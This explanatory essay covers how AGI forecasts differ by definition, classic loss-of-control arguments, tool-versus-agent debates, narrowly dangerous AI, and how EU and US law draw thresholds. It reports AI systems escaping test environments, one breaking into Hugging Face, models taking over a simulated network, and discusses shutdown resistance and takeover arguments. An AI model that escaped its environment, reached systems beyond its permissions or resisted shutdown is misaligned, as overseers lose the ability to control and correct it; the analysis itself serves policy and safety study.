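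The largest change came in November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Even the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, which is a reason to take the evidence seriously but also to be wary of the model.

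Newspapers have misread the AI 2027 project's forecasts by comparing different statistics. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, while his median had already moved to 2028. According to Longterm Wiki, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later compared the old mode with a new median, which made his change of mind look bigger than it was.

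A forecaster's record on nearer events helps somewhat in choosing whom to believe. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on 2025's events as people who expected it later. Records can also expose excessive caution. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts had given a 30% chance or less that this would happen by 2040.

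### Disagreeing about the event or about the world

FutureSearch compared several forecasters' dates for the automation of most purely cognitive labour, but admitted it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that some of them used this definition. Mowshowitz's November essay *Quickly, There's No Time* lists six things people mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a particular ability, an effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Forecasts of different items on this list can differ by years without anyone being wrong.

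That month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls the second event superintelligence, though the AI Futures Project would call it Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He doesn't think current models are close to either level. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

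Two weeks later Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for "full automation" is 2040. Erdil's date and Patel's are ten years apart, but they are for different events. If full automation includes physical work, someone could expect expert-level AI by 2030 and still expect robots to need another decade. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such a system might well meet the Atari condition and come close to building the Ferrari, 13 years before his median for full automation.

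Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how AI will develop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both estimate the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil attributes the difference to whether better AI could keep accelerating research with a fixed stock of computers and data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably could, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident.

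This kind of disagreement is useful because evidence can reduce it. If AI companies' progress sped up greatly without a matching increase in hardware, Erdil should raise his estimate. Patel's main evidence is AI's success in mathematics, which he thinks resembles AI research because persistence and combining known ideas help in both. The resemblance is imperfect, since a computer can easily check a proof, whereas testing a new training method can require a large and expensive experiment.

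Forecasters can still disagree after they agree on definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But until forecasters use the same definitions, nobody can tell how much they really disagree.

### Reading a forecast

Anyone who wants to use a forecast should find the sentence that the forecasters answered and check six things.

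- *Event.* What exactly has to happen? The reader should also check whether the date is a median, a mode or an average, and whether it depends on an assumption, such as AGI arriving before 2100 or nobody slowing down.
- *Breadth.* Does the event cover most tasks or every task, and does it include physical work? Must one system do everything?
- *Level.* Must the system match a typical person, a good professional or the best expert?
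- *Cost.* Must it be cheaper than a person, or may it cost five times as much, or any amount?
- *Deployment.* Must the system merely exist in a laboratory, or must it be on sale, in wide use or changing the economy? In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.
- *Judge.* Who decides whether it has happened, and could they decide without running an expensive test?

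Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to start training doctors for village clinics, who would qualify in 2033, and an official has read a Metaculus forecast that AGI is due in 2030. The Metaculus question doesn't require a system to treat patients, although its 57-subject exam includes some medical questions. It also sets no limit on cost, and a single announced system would satisfy the question even if no clinic could buy it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to what the ministry needs, because the system must be on sale. But it leaves out physical tasks such as examining a patient, and it allows the system to cost five times as much as a doctor, which is too much for a clinic that can barely afford one.

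The ministry would do better to write its own question. It could ask whether, by the end of 2033, a licensed program will handle 90% of consultations at ten named clinics without a doctor, at less than a doctor's salary and with no more serious errors than doctors make now. The national health inspectorate would decide whether this had happened. The ministry should also ask whether any program will be good enough by then, ignoring licences and cost. If forecasters put the chance of a yes at 30% for the first question and 70% for the second, licensing and cost are a bigger obstacle than the technology, and the ministry has some control over both.

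## Checking what generality contributes to an argument about risk

The best-known arguments that people could lose control of AI are about general systems. But some steps in these arguments require only one ability, such as skill at AI research or at breaking into computers. Others depend more on how freely a system can act than on how much it can do. Anyone deciding whether it is safe to wait for AGI before acting on such an argument needs to know which steps require a broad range of abilities.

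### The classic argument

Several writers built up the classic argument over about fifty years. It goes roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. The machine will design a better one, which will design a better one still, until AI is far more capable than people.
3. The resulting system will pursue goals, and will be able to do so in almost any domain.
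4. Its goals could be almost anything, so they may leave no room for human welfare.
5. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, protect its goal from changes and acquire resources.
6. A system far more capable than people could do all this even if they tried to stop it.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the first two steps in 1965. In the passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good imagines a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, Good argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good assumed a completely general machine, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine that excelled at AI research but was very bad at poetry would start the same process.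 It would still be much broader than a chess program, because AI research includes writing code, planning experiments and deciding which ideas are worth trying.

Good called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, and many writers end the quotation there. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people can control it.

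Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a first improvement adds one unit of ability and makes possible a second that adds *r* units, which makes possible a third that adds *r*² units, and so on. The improvements add up to 2 units if *r* is 0.5 and to 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1.1, they pass 15 units after ten rounds and keep growing until something such as a shortage of chips stops them. Yudkowsky treats the size of these returns as an open problem, and Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement about the next few years is largely about how large they are. The returns depend on how AI research works, and a system's skill at unrelated tasks has little effect on them.

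The claim that a system's goals could be almost anything doesn't depend on breadth either. Bostrom (2012) calls this claim the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end, and argues that this skill can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. He notes that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't address how easy it would be to give a system the goal one wants.

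The claim about shared means is harder to classify. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk at the first AGI conference, Omohundro (2009) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources that would let it play more. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence* and added some conditions. For example, the goal has to extend into the future, and software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

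The chess robot in Omohundro's example is narrow only in its goal, although the example can seem like a warning about narrow AI. To stop someone from unplugging it, the robot would need a model of the world that includes its dependence on electricity, people's control of the supply, and ways to influence or evade those people. Deep Blue had no model of any of this and could only choose chess moves, none of which could stop someone from unplugging it.

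Yudkowsky's early work was about this kind of breadth. He used "optimisation" for steering events towards a preferred outcome. His October 2008 post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, argues that a measure of intelligence should divide a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more general system as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. It concedes that nobody can yet turn this into a formal definition. Like Chollet, it emphasises learning, and it compares a driver who has memorised three routes with one who has studied a map of the town.

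So the argument depends on breadth mainly in its third, fifth and sixth steps, and even those steps don't require competence at everything. A system that resisted its operators would have to understand computers, people and probably money, but it wouldn't need unrelated skills such as plumbing.

Two critics think the step about shared means proves less than it seems to. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then a highly intelligent system can have a modest goal, such as translating one document by noon on the computer provided, which gives it hardly any reason to seek power. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow applied decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality would bias them towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but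 found no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Developers don't select goals at random, however, and a company that tells an agent to make as much money as possible has given it the kind of goal Omohundro feared.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues most directly against generality. He claims that general intelligence is itself the hazard, even in a well-behaved machine, because it may be the only survival strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 and already faces dangers of its own making. This comparison is unfair because it sets one species against a whole lineage. Primates have been around for more than 50 million years, and nearly all the species that ever lived without general intelligence are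 extinct. The argument also relies on a single example of a generally intelligent species.

### Autonomy, generality and ability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) thinks people who worry about AGI usually have three properties in mind at once: autonomy (independence of action), generality, and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He suggests that AGI could stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". The table's examples of systems with one of these properties come from *Engineering the future*, in the same work.

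| High in | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Ability only | AlphaGo |
| Autonomy and ability | A self-driving car |
| Generality and ability | A program that answers expert questions in any field but takes no action |
| Autonomy and generality | An agent that attempts any office job and does most of them badly |
| All three | A human being, or full AGI |

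Aguirre considers systems with only one of the three properties the least risky and those with all three unacceptable at present. He doesn't claim that the other systems are harmless. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous if someone misuses it, and contrasts it with a pet tiger.

He uses "high" inconsistently. He writes that only humans currently combine all three properties, which puts "high" at an ordinary human level. But he defines full AGI as matching top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which he says no human can do. Many possible systems fall between these two levels, and readers can't tell from the word "AGI" which of them an argument is about.

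The best reason to worry about generality in particular is that it makes it hard to predict what kinds of things a system can do. A chess program may surprise its makers with a move, but it will only play chess. Aguirre points out that GPT-4's makers trained it to produce text, and it developed many abilities they neither predicted nor intended. The makers of a general system may therefore not know even roughly what they have to test, as they would with a narrow one.

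Different harms need different combinations of the three properties:

| Harm | Ability | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to break into a bank | Hacking | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI rapidly improves AI | AI research | Needed once people are too slow to keep up | Only as much as research requires |
| A system prevents its own shutdown | Planning, computer security, perhaps persuasion | Needed | Enough to understand its own situation |
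| Machines replace most workers | Most jobs | Mostly needed | Thousands of narrow systems could do it |

### Many services or one agent

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether general capability requires a general agent. In his model, *comprehensive AI services*, developers build systems for particular jobs, such as translation or engineering design, and some of these systems help to develop new ones. The collection can therefore produce a system for each new job, which makes it as general as a single machine that could learn the job itself. AI could still improve quickly, because automated research tools would help people make better research tools, but no system in the collection would need a long-term goal.

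Drexler also distinguishes broad knowledge from a broad task. A translation system may work better if it knows a lot about medicine, law and cooking, but its task is still to translate the text it is given. Aguirre similarly favours building capable systems from parts that are individually far from AGI and that people can monitor.

For example, a village clinic could use one program to suggest diagnoses, another to check doses and a third to order supplies, with a nurse approving each result. Together, the programs would do much of what a general medical agent could. Drexler still expects AI services to empower bad actors, and says that they could make dangerous agents easier to build.

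Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving advice will lose to systems that act. If the nurse takes one minute to approve each result, 600 results take ten hours. A clinic that lets its programs act alone will treat more patients for less money, and others will copy it. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose which experiments to run and what to learn from instead of relying on the data people give them.

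*Tools want to become agents* argues that even a program that only writes plans may push its owner in this direction. The program itself is often the owner's most useful resource, so the best plan will tend to give it more to do. This is a danger mainly for owners who follow plans without reading them, but there may be many such owners. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that laboratories are deliberately making AI more agent-like because their users want it.

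Branwen was right about the market, since AI companies now sell agents, and OpenAI's researchers give them tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Software has also moved away from Drexler's collection of specialised systems, since one large model now does thousands of different jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", although the technology had developed very differently from what he had expected. He is partly right, because most agents still receive a limited task and stop when they have finished it. An agent that runs for months with an aim like "increase profits" is much closer to Omohundro's robot.

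Both sides of this debate expect AI to be general enough to do nearly everything, but they disagree about how much freedom to act people will give it.

### A capable system without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants AI systems to be broad and capable but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit an agent, which are to narrow its knowledge, restrict its actions or let it plan only a short way ahead. The paper proposes a different kind of system, *Scientist AI*, designed to understand the world rather than change it.

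One part of Scientist AI generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The developers would train it towards a fixed mathematical objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. This matters because a forecast can affect what it predicts. A system rewarded for accurate election forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that swing the election. To avoid this, people could ask Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

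Bengio and colleagues want to use it for scientific research, for work on safer AI and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Someone would have to choose the limit carefully. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of harm. If every action is at the limit and the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful action on any given day.

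The Scientist AI proposal challenges the assumption that a very capable general system must have goals. Its main weakness is that anyone with access could add them. A short program could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would most likely achieve some aim, and carry out each answer. Together they would be an agent, even though Scientist AI alone is not. People could also ask it how to do something terrible. So a system without goals still needs rules about who may use it and what they may connect it to.

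### Whether AGI marks a turning point

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the arrival of AGI would have no particular significance for safety. Their 2025 AI Snake Oil article, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb clearly worked, and it soon had enormous effects. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be so clear or its effects to come so quickly, because no threshold of ability has special importance and businesses take decades to adopt new technology.

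In discussing loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's *capability*, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its *power*, which is its ability to change its environment. For example, being able to write difficult software is a capability, while permission to order materials and direct experiments is a form of power that people can grant or withhold. They think that businesses will have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision, and that regulators can strengthen those reasons. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer control AI.

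The best answer is that some capabilities produce power that nobody granted. A person or program that is good enough at breaking into computers can use them without permission. If Anyone Builds It mentions an early case from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It could do so only because the testers had misconfigured the environment. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the testers should have configured it better. But as systems improve at finding such mistakes, people have to make fewer of them to keep the same degree of control.

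Slow adoption is also less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs. Most hospitals may take thirty years to adopt a new kind of AI, but the laboratory that built it can use it immediately.

Gradual progress doesn't rule out a critical point either. In the calculation above, improvements to AI add up to 10 units when *r* is 0.9 and grow without limit when it is 1.1. A laboratory could go from 0.9 to 1.1 without noticing anything unusual. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning systems for it. But they add that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since a system could count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself and not count as AGI.

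They are right about that. The replies give reasons to fear a turning point in hacking or in AI research, and neither would have to happen at the same time as AGI.

### Dangerous systems that are not AGI

Narrow AI can be dangerous too, and the clearest examples come from biology and chemistry. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that in under six hours, a program for designing medicines had proposed 40,000 molecules likely to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that specialised design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA suppliers' screening programs didn't reliably detect. They developed patches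 that greatly improved detection, and suppliers adopted them.

None of this software could hold a conversation or plan a holiday. Aguirre says that narrow AI has a predictable scope, and this software did, but a predictable scope can include a very dangerous capability.

General systems add a different risk. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models mostly increase the number of people who can do harm, while biological design tools mostly extend what experts can do. A narrow tool is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it or what to do with the answer. A general assistant can explain both, so the two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

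Narrowness can be dangerous by itself as well, as with MYCIN's advice on cholera.

In February 2026 Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that "we could well be in a world where AI already has these dangerous capabilities". He thought AI's uneven abilities made AGI a poor guide to what would come next. Later events supported him. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist forgery by quantum computers and a candidate for an American standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack, and the model took 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody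 had put it into use, so in this case the discovery prevented harm.

On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A real attack could be harder, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was otherwise well protected, and the institute had not planted a weakness for the models to find.

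Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't meet its standard for employees on any of the tasks it tried. A government waiting for AGI could reasonably have concluded from this that it had more time, but it would have been badly wrong about its computer networks.

These models show that a general system can become dangerous in one field while it is still unreliable in many others. They are not evidence about narrow AI, because they are much broader than a drug-design program. Hacking ability also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction the most, because a system that can take over a network can get access that nobody gave it.

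### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI companies' own safety policies mostly do not address whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area, a model can reach a "High" level, which requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before release, or a "Critical" level, which requires them during development too. The UK institute said its December results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical in cybersecurity.

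This approach lets a company match its precautions to the danger. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from escaping a test environment, and secure servers won't stop a paying customer from asking about pathogens. The approach also produces a threshold that experts can test. They can watch whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task, but they have not agreed on a test for AGI. Because abilities improve at different times, a single threshold for all of them would come too late for some and too early for others.

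Anthropic's decision to strengthen safeguards for Claude Opus 4, for example, did not depend on whether the model was AGI. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it was adding the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model could do this.

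Such lists cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. This is a small problem for a protein-design program, whose makers can list most of what it might do, but a much bigger one for a general model, which may have abilities that nobody has looked for. A general model therefore needs a longer list of tests, along with some open-ended testing by people looking for surprises. Testers also need to connect the model to the specialised tools it could use outside the tests, because a model that falls below the threshold on its own may exceed it with those tools.

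### Questions for an argument that mentions AGI

Someone who meets a claim about the risks of AGI can ask the following.

- *What goes wrong?* "AGI could be catastrophic" covers a terrorist with a chatbot and a machine that resists shutdown, and these call for different precautions.
- *Which ability does it need, and at what level?* If one ability is enough, a test of that ability is more useful than a forecast of AGI.
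- *What else must the system be able to do?* A system that outwits its operators needs some understanding of people and computers, but few arguments need competence at every human task.
- *Must it act without supervision?* If so, who would give it access, and could it get access without them?
- *Must it have a long-term goal?* An argument that depends on shared means is weaker for a system that gets limited tasks and stops.
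- *Could something narrower do the same harm?* This includes a specialised tool in the hands of an expert, and several tools that a person or a language model combines.
- *What would people see beforehand?* A useful argument names a result that would show the danger getting closer.

Suppose an official at the health ministry writes that AGI could help terrorists start a pandemic, so the ministry should review its rules on laboratories and DNA suppliers when AGI arrives. This harm requires knowledge of biology and a malicious person. It doesn't require autonomy, a machine with goals, or competence in most other fields, and narrow design tools can contribute to it. The ministry should therefore review the rules now and ask for regular results from tests of AI systems' ability in biology.

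A colleague warns that AGI could take over the hospitals' computers and prevent anyone from switching it off. Such a takeover would require a system that acts by itself and understands its situation, so today's diagnostic programs don't pose this threat. But the system wouldn't have to be able to do every job, and the December tests suggest that the hacking skills may already exist. The ministry can limit which computers its agents can reach, keep backups that no agent can alter, and make sure the staff can run the wards for a day without the network.

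## Choosing where a law or policy draws the line

Experts can test a model for one dangerous ability, but lawmakers must decide which companies have to run the test, and on which systems. They have mostly chosen systems by what people use them for, how much computation went into training them, what they can do in tests, or a name such as AGI or superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act combines use, computation and capability. Names such as AGI appear mainly in American bills, orders and petitions.

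### Intended use

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, dealt almost entirely with how AI is used. The Act bans a few uses, and authorities began enforcing those bans in August 2026. Banned systems include those that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or carry out certain kinds of social scoring, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Other uses, such as screening job applicants, are "high-risk" and carry duties such as keeping records and having a person oversee the system.

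This approach suits harms that don't depend on how advanced the software is. A crude program that turns down job applicants because of their age does the same damage as a sophisticated one, and a rule about hiring covers both. The approach also puts duties on whoever chose how to use the software. Gao (2026), in Yicai's *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*, describes a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to target advertisements. The shop, not just the software's maker, has to post a notice telling customers about this.

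It is hard to regulate a model by its use when it has no particular use. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and its developer couldn't know whether a customer would use it to write a poem or reject a job applicant. Leaving every duty to the customer wouldn't have worked either, since a hospital that rents a model can't inspect how the developer trained it. The negotiators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models. Rules about uses also don't cover harm that nobody intended. Gao reports that in July two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had chosen to use them that way.

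Enforcing rules on how AI is used also takes a lot of officials. According to Gao, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the European Commission about their national contact point for enforcement. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### What "general-purpose" means in the EU

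The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. A company can't easily tell from this whether its own model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a complete list of the necessary tasks and abilities was not feasible. They offer an indicator instead. A model probably counts if

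- its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single sums on decimal numbers) to train it, and
- it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token (word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10<sup>23</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of billion-parameter models trained on a lot of data. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission first suggested 10<sup>22</sup>. It raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were academic research projects, which the Act wasn't meant to cover. The Stack, a technology news site, reported at the time that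 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The indicator can be wrong in either direction, and when it is, the definition takes priority. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations only to transcribe speech. It generates language and is well over the threshold, but it isn't general-purpose because it does just one kind of task. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

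A model can meet the EU's definition of a general-purpose model without being an AGI. The definition doesn't compare the model with people, and "competently" sets a much lower standard than matching a skilled adult. A billion-parameter chatbot from 2025 could meet it, even though it would have done an accountant's job very badly. So could an image generator that can't hold a conversation. Lawmakers cared about breadth because other companies build products on these models and need to know what the models can and can't do. Providers must therefore document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

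### Computation and systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

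Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, even if training hadn't started. The two versions would probably be almost equally capable.

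The company could argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it would have to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores. Its safeguards wouldn't exempt the model, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Counting operations is useful mainly because a company can estimate the total before training a model. This lets a regulator prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet, which no test of ability allows. The total is also fairly hard to dispute.

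But the Commission itself calls computation an "imperfect proxy". As training methods improve, models need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Computation spent on answering questions doesn't count as training, although it can improve the answers a great deal, as it did for OpenAI's o3 on the ARC puzzles. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, but teaching a large model a dangerous speciality could take far less.

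Thresholds also differ between jurisdictions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The Act's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts small companies from those duties, but it also exempts a laboratory with a very capable model and few customers.

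If the largest training runs quadruple in size every year, some model will cross a threshold set at ten times today's largest run in about 20 months. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, and the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold. Any rule of this kind needs such provisions, but they only work if officials use them.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set different thresholds for different subjects. It required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

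### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't penalise breaches until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

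Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It is less clear how much testing the office can do itself. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, so the office will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

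The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that it is unclear whether the Act covers models still being tested. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, and expects providers to manage systemic risks from then on. A company could therefore argue that the Act didn't cover a model it was only testing, and the Commission could disagree. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this, since the Commission's guidelines aren't binding on providers.

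### Tested capability

Under the EU's AI Act, the test for systemic risk is a model's capabilities, and the number of operations used to train it serves as a proxy. The Act calls for technical tools and benchmarks to measure "high-impact capabilities" and leaves the Commission to specify them. AI companies' own safety policies also set capability thresholds, for example in biology or hacking.

A test of ability measures something closer to what lawmakers care about than a count of operations does. A law based on such a test would cover a small model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens and exempt a huge one that wasn't dangerous.

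The EU's standard, though, rises as the most advanced models improve, because it compares each model with them. The Commission confirms that the standard doesn't refer to any fixed level. This keeps the heaviest duties on a few leading companies. But a fixed level makes more sense for some dangers, since a model that can help someone make a nerve agent can still do so after a better model comes out.

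Any rule based on capability also depends on good testing. A regulator who relied on GPT-5.5's very low score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been misled by the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. A company that wants a low score can easily get one by testing a model without its tools or giving it too little time. The rule therefore has to specify the test conditions or let an independent tester choose them.

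The United States has relied largely on voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, before and after release. The agreements didn't cover every leading company or require anyone to publish the results. Some bills in Congress would require certain models to be tested before release.

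### The US definition and the "Super Intelligence" order

The definition of AI that the US Congress adopted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 doesn't mention how broad a system's abilities are. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", including spam filters and chess programs. This is useful for a law that funds research or coordinates agencies, where leaving something out would be the bigger mistake, but it would be far too broad for a law that required a licence.

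On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, and it gives "Super Intelligence" the legal meaning "artificial intelligence" already had.

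The order also asks the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of the new term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports a 60-day deadline, which fell on November 28. No proposal appears to have become public. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the old definition as current on December 6 and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately.

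If the drafters define "Super Intelligence" as broadly as the old term, only the name changes. If they limit it to the most advanced systems, agencies will have spent months applying the term to things it does not cover, and programs that Congress funded for AI in general could lose part of their scope. Wiley expects any proposal to affect several related laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act.

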